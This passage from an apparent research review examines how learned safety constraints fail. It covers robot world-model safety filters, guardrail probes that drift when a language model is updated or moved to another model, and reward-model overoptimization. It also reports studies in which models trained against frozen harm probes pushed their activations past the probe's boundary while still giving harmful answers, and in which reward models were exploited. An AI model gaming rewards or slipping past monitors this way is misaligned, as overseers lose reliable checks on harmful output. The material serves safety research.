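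Khan and Šiljak found a likely reason by altering the predictors' inputs. The predictions depended on the block's position but not on how it had responded to earlier pushes, which would reveal a change in friction. Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that a more varied ensemble would help. They tested only one task, and their predictors had much less training than the published model, but they found that the published model's predictions didn't depend on the block's response either.

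Long predictions cause another problem. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of world model that UNISafe and Cao and Bansal use, on four simulated movement tasks. They had the model predict 50 steps from familiar and unfamiliar states, then ran the same actions in the simulator. From unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level of familiar ones, while the error in the body's position kept growing. The predicted movements seemed to drift back towards situations common in training. The model also overestimated rewards.

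This is less damaging to UNISafe than it may seem, because the Bellman equation keeps the lowest margin in an imagined sequence. One step with high disagreement is therefore enough to mark the whole sequence as unsafe, even if disagreement falls afterwards. Sequences that start somewhere familiar and gradually drift into error are a more serious problem. Berger and colleagues found that disagreement stayed low throughout such sequences, so UNISafe has nothing to detect. They describe their evidence for the drift itself as qualitative.

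Hansen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and tested three warning signals. The first, which resembles ensemble disagreement, is the spread of results when the model generates the same prediction several times from different random noise. The second turns a predicted latent into an image, encodes the image again and measures how far the latent has moved. The third measures how much a prediction changes while the model is still computing it.

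On new recordings from the same tasks, all three signals correlated at about 0.8 with the quality of the model's predictions. They also identified tasks on which the predictions were worse than repeating the last image, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.94. But the amount of motion in the scene, a much simpler measure, had an AUC of 0.93 on that test. Khan and Šiljak likewise found that disagreement mostly followed how much the block was moving.

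The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of error. Hansen and Wang looked for gaps in the training data, in worlds whose physics had not changed. In that setting, a warning signal can also guide data collection. When they used one to choose which actions to record, 50 recordings for each of ten new tasks raised the average task score from 0.28 to 0.33, close to the 0.36 achieved with recordings from experts or people. But such a signal can't be relied on to detect a slippery floor that looks like an ordinary one.

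Disagreement becomes less useful away from the training data, even when the physics stays the same. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between disagreement and prediction error in situations produced by a policy trained for the task. In situations produced by random actions, the correlation was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Tests with robot arms

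Cao and Bansal next simulated a robot arm that places a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they made no deliberate change to the simulated world, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others. In one run, the ordinary filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to save, while theirs intervened earlier.

They then created mismatches by changing the time step the model assumed or by feeding it old images. With these mismatches, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled because it repeatedly classified the situation as unfamiliar and its safety policy couldn't return the system to a familiar one. Cao and Bansal's filter had somewhat more failures but completed the task most often. It also left more runs unfinished than before, partly because the task policy had never learned to continue after an interruption. Where a failure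 is irreversible and a stall only wastes time, UNISafe's behavior may be the better choice.

A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The team replayed 60 missed throws and 60 successful ones with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. They split the replays equally among normal throws, sudden forceful throws, and normal operation with images two-thirds of a second old.

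All four filters prevented many of the misses in normal throws. In forceful throws, UNISafe and the new filter prevented many, but the ordinary filter and ACoFi prevented few. UNISafe did well because its ensemble flagged the jerk as an unfamiliar action. With old images, the new filter prevented twice as many misses as the best of the other three. The old images still looked normal, and in the example the team shows, the disagreement within UNISafe's ensemble stayed below its threshold.

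The exact rates are uncertain because each condition had only 20 missed throws. Replays also favor UNISafe. The recorded movements continue whatever the filter does, so the robot can't get stuck as it did in the simulation.

The new filter takes about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second. Cao and Bansal state that the filter is reactive and does not formally guarantee safety. Calibrating the cap also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration recordings, which may not be true once the filter starts making recovery movements that those recordings lack.

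The filter reacts to prediction errors, so it can prevent harm only if an error occurs beforehand. This happened with the car because it entered the slippery zone some distance from the obstacle. If the first wrong prediction is the one that topples the vase, the filter has no earlier error to respond to.

The measured error also depends on the encoder, and it can be zero when the encoder leaves out the danger, as in the hidden-coordinate example. Hansen and Wang describe a related failure, in which their encoder represented an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data. A world model that starts from the wrong walls could predict the next latent correctly, because the encoder may put the same wrong walls in that latent too.

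## What happens to a constraint when the model is updated

When a developer releases a new version of a language model, the same prompt produces different activations, which researchers call representation drift. A probe trained on the old version keeps its weights and threshold, so it then scores activations unlike those in its training data. Training a new probe for every release requires labelled prompts and fresh activations, so developers would like to keep the old one if it still works.

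Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much changes to the latents affect a classifier. One reports that tiny changes reduce a classifier's accuracy to chance, and the other that large changes barely affect it.

### Simulated drift

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained linear classifiers to detect toxic comments from two small Qwen models' activations, which were scaled to length 1. They simulated a model update by perturbing the activations for the test comments, without updating either model. At a drift setting of σ = 0.02, which they describe as a turn of about 1°, the AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.5. The classifier's average confidence fell by only 14%, and it made 72% of its errors with high confidence.

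Confidence can stay high because noise can change a score's sign without bringing it closer to zero. For example, if noise turns a score of 2 into −2, the output changes from 88% confidence that a comment is toxic to 88% confidence that it is harmless. A developer who monitors only average confidence could miss the failure.

However, the figure of 1° is wrong for the random noise in this experiment. The team added independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates, so the length of the noise is about

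√896 × 0.02 = 0.6

The latent has length 1, and the random noise has length 0.6 and is nearly perpendicular to it, so the latent turns by arctan(0.6), or about 31°. The paper's signal-to-noise calculation uses the square of this noise length, 896 × 0.02² = 0.36. A typical coordinate of a unit vector with 896 dimensions is only 0.033, so noise of 0.02 per coordinate is more than half as large as the coordinates it changes.

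The team also tried directional drift, which adds the same vector σv to every latent. At σ = 0.02, this turns each latent by about 1°, but it changes every score w · z + b by the same amount, σ(w · v), so the order of the scores stays the same. Scaling the latents back to length 1 should disturb the order only slightly, because the scaling factors for different comments are almost equal. The AUC should therefore barely move, yet Sahoo and colleagues report that it fell to about chance with every kind of drift. The formula in their appendix doesn't explain that result, so the experiment may have differed from its description.

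They also warn in their appendix that the simulated drift "may not reflect real model update drift mechanisms". They claim that instruction tuning makes toxic comments harder to separate, but their evidence is a comparison between a base model of 0.6 billion parameters and an instruction-tuned one of 4 billion, so the difference in size could explain the result.

### Eight real successors

To test real updates, Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was the developer's own chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, training the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its larger R1 model.

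The table shows the change in the probe's AUC on XSTest and the rotation of the safety direction, which runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

| Base model | AUC on base | Change, distilled | Rotation, distilled | Change, chat | Rotation, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
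| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

A loss is still possible, because the uncertainty ranges include a drop of up to 0.045, and Tsatsos considers them too narrow. But the changes were also small on OR-Bench, which was not used to train the probes, ranging from −0.015 to +0.053.

A rotation of 35° sounds large, but simple geometry predicts only a small loss. Suppose the safe and unsafe scores form two bell curves with the same spread, and their centres are d spreads apart. Then

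AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Rotating the safety direction by an angle θ away from the probe's direction shrinks d to d · cos θ. A probe trained directly on the distilled Llama model has an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to d = 2.09. With θ = 35.1°, d falls to 1.71 and the AUC to 0.886. The transferred probe did slightly better, at 0.897.

In all four distilled models, the transferred probe kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angle. Part of the rotation is probably in directions that don't affect the probe's weighted sum.

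The safety direction also didn't rotate unusually far. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Under distillation, these rotated about as far as the safety direction, and the one for prompt length rotated farther in every family.

The size of the movement can't explain why the two studies disagree. In a preliminary run, the activations of individual prompts in the distilled models had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.96 with those in the base models, which corresponds to angles of 16° to 38°. The random noise that Sahoo and colleagues added turned their latents by 31°, which is within that range. The studies differ in how the examples move. An update applies the same new weights to every prompt, so the activations of similar prompts tend to move together and mostly keep their order. Independent noise moves even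 two nearly identical comments in unrelated directions.

Tsatsos's result covers only two kinds of update. The study left out models trained by reinforcement learning alone because the available ones had hardly changed from their base models, so they couldn't be used to test whether a probe still works after a change.

A probe can also keep working after an update without tracking harm. If it partly detects alarming vocabulary, it can continue to do so, because updating the model doesn't change the words in a prompt. The original probes beat the best classifier that saw only the prompt's text by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC on XSTest, but by 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench.

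### A stable ranking and a wrong threshold

The same probes raised more false alarms on the distilled models, although the AUC hardly changed. At the same threshold, they flagged 38–68% of the benign but alarming OR-Bench prompts, compared with 29–42% on the base models.

Both results are possible because the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, T. If benign scores have mean m₀ and spread s₀, and harmful scores have mean m₁ and spread s₁, then for bell-shaped scores

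AUC = Φ( (m₁ − m₀) / √(s₀² + s₁²) )

refusal rate = 1 − Φ( (T − m₀) / s₀ )

miss rate = Φ( (T − m₁) / s₁ )

Suppose benign scores are centred on 0 and harmful scores on 3, both with a spread of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign prompts. The table shows what four updates would do.

| Effect of the update | AUC | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1% | 25% |
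| All scores rise by 1.3 | 0.98 | 15% | 2% |
| All scores fall by 1.3 | 0.98 | 0.01% | 73% |
| Only harmful scores fall, by 1 | 0.92 | 1% | 63% |

Users would soon complain about the second update. The third is more dangerous, because false alarms almost disappear while most attacks get through.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested guardrail probes on 16 public model updates. For each update, they set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts on the old model, then used the same probe and threshold on the new one. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 comparisons. The share of benign prompts flagged at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058.

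They also tested a warning rule based on changes in AUC, using criteria from an earlier study. Across a larger set of comparisons that included other layers, this rule detected only 1.9% of the cases in which the flag rate had doubled or halved. A better check, which needs no labels, runs stored benign prompts through the new model and estimates the new flag rate from the mean and spread of their scores. It detected 91.8% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved and correctly cleared 89.8% of the others.

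When Shire and Kim fine-tuned a model themselves, safety training changed the probe's flag rate more than the same amount of general training did. An update meant to make a model safer may therefore be especially likely to disrupt its probe.

Recalibrating the threshold on benign prompts brought the flag rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. This fully repairs the constraint after the second and third updates in the table above. It does not help after the fourth, where the flag rate is already correct but the scores for harmful prompts have moved.

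*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems after a much more damaging update. The team fine-tuned six chat models on 100 harmful examples, after which the models refused almost no harmful requests. Probes trained on the original models still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.995 in 72 tests. But with the old threshold, accuracy was 60% or lower in 49 of those tests. Resetting the threshold using only benign prompts worked well in some cases and failed in others, with accuracy ranging from 45% to 97%.

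Lee and colleagues also tested base models with no safety training. These models separated harmful from benign prompts almost as well as the chat models built from them, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.94 compared with 0.95 to 0.98. Models seem to learn the distinction mostly during pretraining, which would explain why it survives so many later changes.

Some model updates break a safety constraint written in learned representations. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* reports that ordinary domain training on benign data destroyed the harmful–benign boundary in Granite Guardian, a model built to classify unsafe text. Its refusal rate fell from 85% to zero. Training a model against its own probe is a separate danger. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows that this can push activations across the probe's fixed boundary.

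### Moving a probe to a different model

A successor inherits its base model's activation coordinates, but an unrelated model has its own. The activations at each token are 2,560 numbers in Qwen3-4B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, so a probe trained on one has the wrong number of weights for the other.

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, translated probes between six models from four families, which gives 30 ordered pairs. They ran 600 ordinary sentences through both models of a pair and looked for the rotation R that best maps one set of activations onto the other:

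minimize Σ ‖R aᵢ − bᵢ‖²

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' activations for sentence i, after subtracting each model's average. If the old probe has weights w, the new one has weights Rw. The method needs no labels from the new model, so it suits cases where the original training texts are gone or private. If the texts are still available, Alpman and Altun recommend training a new probe.

The translated probes worked well for properties of the prompt, keeping between 94% and 99.5% of the new model's own above-chance AUC on three tasks, including detecting unsafe XSTest prompts. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) also reports that simple maps can transfer probes between models of different sizes.

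The translation worked less well for sycophancy, which here means that a model changes its answer to agree with the user. The AUC of logistic-regression probes fell from 0.82 to 0.62. For a simpler probe that uses only the direction between the two classes' average activations, it fell from 0.78 to 0.71.

Much of this loss comes from label disagreement between the models, not from the map. A request for bomb-making instructions is harmful whichever model receives it, but a question that makes one model change its answer may not affect another. The models agreed only weakly on which questions changed their answers. The old probe was predicting the old model's behavior, so no rotation can correct for this disagreement. On questions where the user's opinion contradicted the model's, it accounted for 98% of the simpler probe's loss.

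The translated probes also did poorly on 4,000-token documents containing hidden malicious instructions, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.76. But probes trained on short texts from the new model reached only 0.77, so the transfer caused little of that weakness.

After translation, the simpler probes caught 81% of unsafe prompts and the logistic probes caught 51%, with thresholds set to flag 5% of safe XSTest prompts. Logistic regression also uses directions in which activations vary little, which help on the original model but correspond poorly between models.

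### An update that changes beliefs

Some probes detect whether a model represents a statement as true, and an update can change that representation too. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained models on synthetic documents about an invented AI company. The training made the models treat the company as real, but it also made them distinguish fact from fiction less well in general. When asked in various ways whether Harry Potter was real, the original Qwen3-14B put the probability at 1%, and the trained version put it at 55%.

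The team had trained truth probes on the original models using simple statements about cities, numbers and translations. They tested how well the unchanged probes separated real people, places and things from fictional or made-up ones. In one version of the update, they trained the chat model directly. In the other, which they call grafting, they trained the base model and added the resulting weight changes to the chat model.

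| AUC of the old probe | Original model | Grafted update | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Some of the drop for Qwen may reflect a real change in the model rather than a failure of the probe. The models trained directly also gave more wrong answers about what exists. On ordinary true and false statements, the probe's AUC for these models fell only from 1.00 to about 0.98, or from 0.98 to 0.90 in chat format. The probe had therefore become somewhat less accurate, but probably not enough to explain the whole drop.

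For Llama, direct training barely changed the ranking, but it shrank the gap between the probe's average probabilities for real and made-up things from 29 percentage points to 11. A threshold chosen on the original model could easily be wrong for the trained one.

If an update leads a model to believe that a dangerous procedure is safe, a probe that relies on this belief can miss the harm even if it reads the belief perfectly.

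### The size of the drift

It is risky to skip these tests just because an update moves the activations only a little. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmful examples while penalizing any movement of its activations away from those of the original model. Between training steps 120 and 480, the average distance from the original activations stayed at about 35, but the share of answers to malicious requests that a moderation model classified as harmful rose from 12% to 59%.

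The distance between the models' weights was no better a warning sign. In a similar run that penalized this distance, the distance fell from 0.90 to 0.88 while the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%.

In Lu and colleagues' experiment, harmless training on movie reviews moved the activations further than the harmful training did. This comparison is weaker evidence, since only the harmful run had a penalty on movement. They also measured the model's answers, not a probe's accuracy. Their result still shows that a small average distance doesn't prove an update is safe, because the average leaves out which activations moved and in what direction.

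Other geometric measures have similar limits. In Tsatsos's study, the angle of rotation didn't predict the change in AUC. Alpman and Altun tried more flexible maps, which all matched the two models' activations on ordinary sentences more closely than a rotation did but transferred probes less well. The maps matched more closely partly because they shrank directions that matter little for ordinary sentences, and some of those directions carry the information a probe needs. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for changes in how harmful and benign text separate in activation space. It classified 10 of 14 models correctly, so it is useful as a warning but can't replace testing the probe.

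### What to check after an update

The refusal rate depends only on the scores of benign prompts, so a developer can measure it and reset the threshold using only stored benign prompts. With a 1% target, only about ten of 1,000 prompts score above the threshold, so the true rate can easily differ from the target by half a percentage point.

The prompts used to set the threshold also have to resemble real traffic. When Alpman and Altun set a 5% threshold on benign prompts from a different dataset, their translated probes flagged 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Probes trained directly on the new model flagged 27%, so the error came mainly from the choice of prompts.

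The miss rate depends on how harmful prompts score, so measuring it requires labelled harmful prompts, not benign ones. Preferably, there should be enough prompts for each kind of harm to test it separately, because an update can weaken detection of one kind while the average stays the same. A developer who kept the old test set can run it through the new model without relabelling it, as long as the labels describe the prompts and not the old model's responses.

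After a model is updated, labels that describe its behavior may no longer be correct. A probe for sycophancy or deception needs answers from the new model, with new labels. So does a probe that checks answers for harmful content, because the new model may word such answers differently.

A robot with a new encoder would need even more work. Its conformal threshold was set using scores from the old encoder, so the guarantee on misses no longer applies. If the developer kept the camera images of the calibration hazards, they can re-encode them and recalibrate the threshold. But the margin function, the value function and the world model's predictor were also trained on the old latents. A new threshold can limit how many hazards the filter accepts, but it can't improve the safety policy's ability to escape from them.

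## What happens when a system is optimized against the constraint

Optimization favors whatever the constraint scores well, including what it scores well by mistake, whereas an ordinary update changes a model's latents without regard to the constraint. This happens when a developer trains a language model on a reward model's scores, or when a planner searches for actions that a filter accepts. The constraint therefore misjudges more of the resulting answers and actions than it would in an ordinary sample.

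Simple selection already has this effect. Suppose an answer's score is its true value V plus an independent error X, both normally distributed with an average of zero. An answer with score s then has an expected true value of

E[V | score = s] = s · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that half of the apparent gain is real when an answer's true value and the error in its score have equal variances. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 answers has an average score of about 3.5 but an average true value of about 1.8. A score without errors would have picked an answer with an average true value of about 2.5.

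Under these assumptions, stronger selection always helps, but less than the scores indicate. If a system gets worse as its score rises, the errors must violate the assumptions.

### Rare, very large errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if errors are heavy-tailed and true values aren't, a very high score usually comes from a huge error on an otherwise ordinary answer. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than exponentially.

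The table compares two kinds of error with the same variance. True values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the heavy-tailed errors follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Answers scoring above | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.3 |

Mild selection works about equally well whether errors are light-tailed or heavy-tailed. With heavy-tailed errors, stricter selection eventually does no better than picking answers at random. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

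Developers rely on RLHF's penalty for drift to limit such failures. It usually measures drift as the KL divergence between the trained model's answers and the original model's:

KL = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

Here P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities that the trained and original models give answer y. If training doubles the probability of half the answers and eliminates the rest, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

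Kwa and colleagues prove that a heavy-tailed score can rise without limit while the KL divergence shrinks to zero. With the heavy-tailed errors above, suppose training makes 1% of answers come from those with errors above 1,000. The average score rises by about 15, and the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. If one answer in 10,000 comes from those with errors above 100,000 instead, the average rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.0024 nats. Nearly all answers are unchanged in both cases, so true quality hardly changes.

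If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper bound, relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit. The team found mostly light tails in the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A model that used the best one in 1% of its answers would have gained 0.02 points with a divergence of 13 nats, so the catastrophic case did not appear. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and the team measured scores rather than errors.

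The assumption that a score's errors are independent of an answer's true quality is the weaker one. Suppose the score is exact for very good and very bad answers but has large random errors for ordinary ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to ordinary answers, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero.

### Many attempts at a filter

Each further attempt gives a safety filter another chance to miss a hazard, as in the maze. If it misses 2% of hazards and a planner proposes 100 hazardous actions, the chance that it accepts at least one is

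1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The formula assumes that all 100 proposals are hazardous and that the filter misses each one independently with the same probability. Near-copies of one action get similar scores, so 100 of them are only slightly more likely than one to produce a miss. If a planner uses the filter's score to guide its search, the chance of a miss can be much higher than the formula gives, because later proposals concentrate where the filter is wrong.

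How often a planner takes hazardous actions also depends on its goal. Suppose that at each decision it compares 1,000 actions, 50 of which are hazardous shortcuts that score higher on its goal than any safe action, and carries out the highest-scoring action the filter accepts. If the filter has an independent 2% chance of missing each shortcut, at least one gets through in 64% of decisions, and the planner takes a hazardous shortcut each time.

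Keeping the chance of missing any of 100 hazardous proposals below 2% requires a miss rate of about 0.02% per proposal, and conformal calibration at that level takes about 5,000 recorded hazards. Limiting the number of attempts requires less data. If the system stops after five proposals, the chance of a miss is at most about 10% under the same assumptions.

### Training against a reward model

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when optimization continues for a long time. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a language model against the smaller models and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

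They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The other method was reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

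The fitted constants α and β describe the early gain and the later loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.2, numbers chosen only for easy arithmetic, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls back to zero at d = 5. The peak corresponds to a divergence of 6.25 nats, or choosing the best of about 1,400 answers.

For reinforcement learning, setting the slope α − β log d − β to zero gives a peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the height is βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is 1.79 at d = 4.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 20 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

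Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimizing against them did less damage. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. The penalty worked like stopping training early, though this result may depend on the training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues more generally that a reward model has to be reliable on the answers that optimization produces, as well as accurate on held-out comparisons.

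One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 100, the top answer described a tornado, which the small model scored much higher than the sponge but the gold model scored −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore scored a pothole higher than the right answer, so it is an imperfect measure too. The experiment doesn't measure how far the gold model's scores differ from what people want, only the gap between the two models.

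*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, so overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward model.

### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of preference data to this picture. They prove, for normally distributed true values, that

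gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of the true values, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The best of N normally distributed values is at most σ√(2 log N) above average, so the data can't support more selection than that.

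With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the bound stops rising at 8.7 nats, where the gain is at most 4.2σ. Ten times as much data raises the maximum gain to 4.7σ. The bound explains why further optimization stops helping, but not why it makes answers worse.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label M comparisons for much smaller reward models, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest of these, a curve proportional to √log M plus a constant explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M and 57% for one in M. This is strong evidence that the highest gold score grows very slowly with M, but weaker evidence for the exact square root, especially with noisy labels. The experiments tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, without training a language model or using human labels.

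### Outliers in the reward model's latent space

Developers can't consult a gold model during real training, so they need another warning sign. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for one in the reward model's latents. Their reward model, InfoRM, predicts preferences from a compressed latent. Its loss penalizes the information this latent holds about the text, so training favors keeping only what helps predict the preference.

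They then compare each new answer's latent s with latents of answers from before reinforcement learning, which have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

distance = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation relative to the usual spread in its direction. A deviation of 0.5 counts as 0.5 where the standard deviation is 1, but as 5 where it is 0.1. If the original latents follow a normal distribution, one can set a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers. If the share of flagged answers then grows during training, that is a sign of over-optimization.

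Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model were clear outliers. Subtracting the distance from the reward worked better than a KL penalty on Llama 2 7B. On prompts testing helpfulness, GPT-4 rated the answers from the distance penalty better in 57% of comparisons and those from the KL penalty better in 13%. The advantage was much smaller on prompts testing harmlessness, at 30% to 24%.

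GPT-4 also labeled which answers counted as exploiting the reward model, using a list of common patterns, so the method could look successful even if it missed exploits that GPT-4 also missed. Miao and colleagues found the outliers only in InfoRM's compressed latents, not in ordinary reward models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) examines the language model's hidden states instead. In its case study, a reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies, and the over-optimized answers had visibly different hidden states from normal ones.

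An outlier is an unusual answer, though not necessarily a harmful one. Outliers might include a new and better kind of answer, but they would not include harmful answers that the original model often gave.

### Training against a probe

A probe can also supply the training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tests whether this makes a language model safer or only lowers the probe's score. The experiments on harm used Mistral 7B, which never had safety training, and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. Both models comply with most harmful requests.

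The researchers trained probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. The language model then wrote answers to new prompts, and training minimized

L = mean over tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β · KL

A positive probe score z means the probe classifies a token's activations as harmful. As in the robot's hinge loss, a token adds nothing to the loss once it is far enough on the safe side (z ≤ −1). The KL term limits changes to the model's answers on harmless prompts.

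The researchers kept the probe frozen in one version. In another, they continued training it after every update to the language model, using the same labelled answers but fresh activations. They tried single linear probes and groups of 16 probes on learned features, similar to the Safety Polytope. The table shows an AI judge's average harmfulness rating, from 0 to 1, for the answers to 40 new requests.

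| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One frozen probe | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One updated probe | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 16 frozen probes | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 16 updated probes | 0.01 | 0.05 |

With frozen probes, training reduced the probe loss to zero, but the models still gave harmful answers. Training had moved the activations for both harmful and harmless text to the safe side of the old boundary, though a new probe could still separate them. Updating the probes moved the boundary along with the activations, so training had to change the answers too.

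All the models in the table kept at least 95% of their original performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. The ones trained with updated probes also stayed much less harmful than before under two standard jailbreak attacks. The researchers note that these attacks weren't designed for this defence, so the result doesn't show that the defence is secure.

The safety was easy to undo. Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the harm rating of the Llama model trained with 16 updated probes from 0.09 to 0.83. The same fine-tuning raised the rating of the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had conventional safety training, only from 0.11 to 0.12.

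To make Qwen3 14B more honest, the team trained it against probes for instructed lies. They tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. When asked to prove that the *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers and suppressed records, while the trained model replied that the animal was real. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one probe, and to 70% or 75% with groups of 16 probes.

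These gains are probably somewhat too high. The researchers chose the training step that gave the most honest answers on 100 prompts, then reported the result on those same prompts. Each percentage has a standard error of about five points, so picking the best of up to 30 steps favors steps that scored high partly by chance. For harm, they chose the step on one set of prompts and tested it on another, which avoids this problem.

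### A recipe in reply to a bomb request

The models trained against harm probes almost never refused outright. They changed the subject, left the useful parts out of instructions, or produced broken text, with Mistral especially prone to the last. These answers give a malicious user little help, so the fall in harm is real, but a developer is unlikely to want them. The probe loss only penalizes certain activations and doesn't specify what a good answer looks like.

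When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model wrote that a "bomb" can be a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. In another answer, it gave a dessert recipe. A fresh probe classified the dessert answer as harmless overall but still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb".

The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable. But the word "bomb" in a dessert recipe is harmless, which suggests that the probe also responds to something other than harm. The training labels contribute to this because they mark every token in a harmful answer as "harmful", so words common in such answers can get high scores wherever they appear. This is one example, but it fits the earlier finding that probes flagged harmless requests phrased like harmful ones.

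Fresh probes kept their accuracy after training. On held-out text, their AUC for harm was between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. For instructed lies, it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. Honesty on the MASK prompts was harder to detect, with a fresh probe reaching only 0.69 to 0.72 after training, compared with 0.73 before. The main test used labelled answers from existing datasets, so it doesn't show how well a fresh probe would catch harmful answers that the trained model writes itself.

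### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

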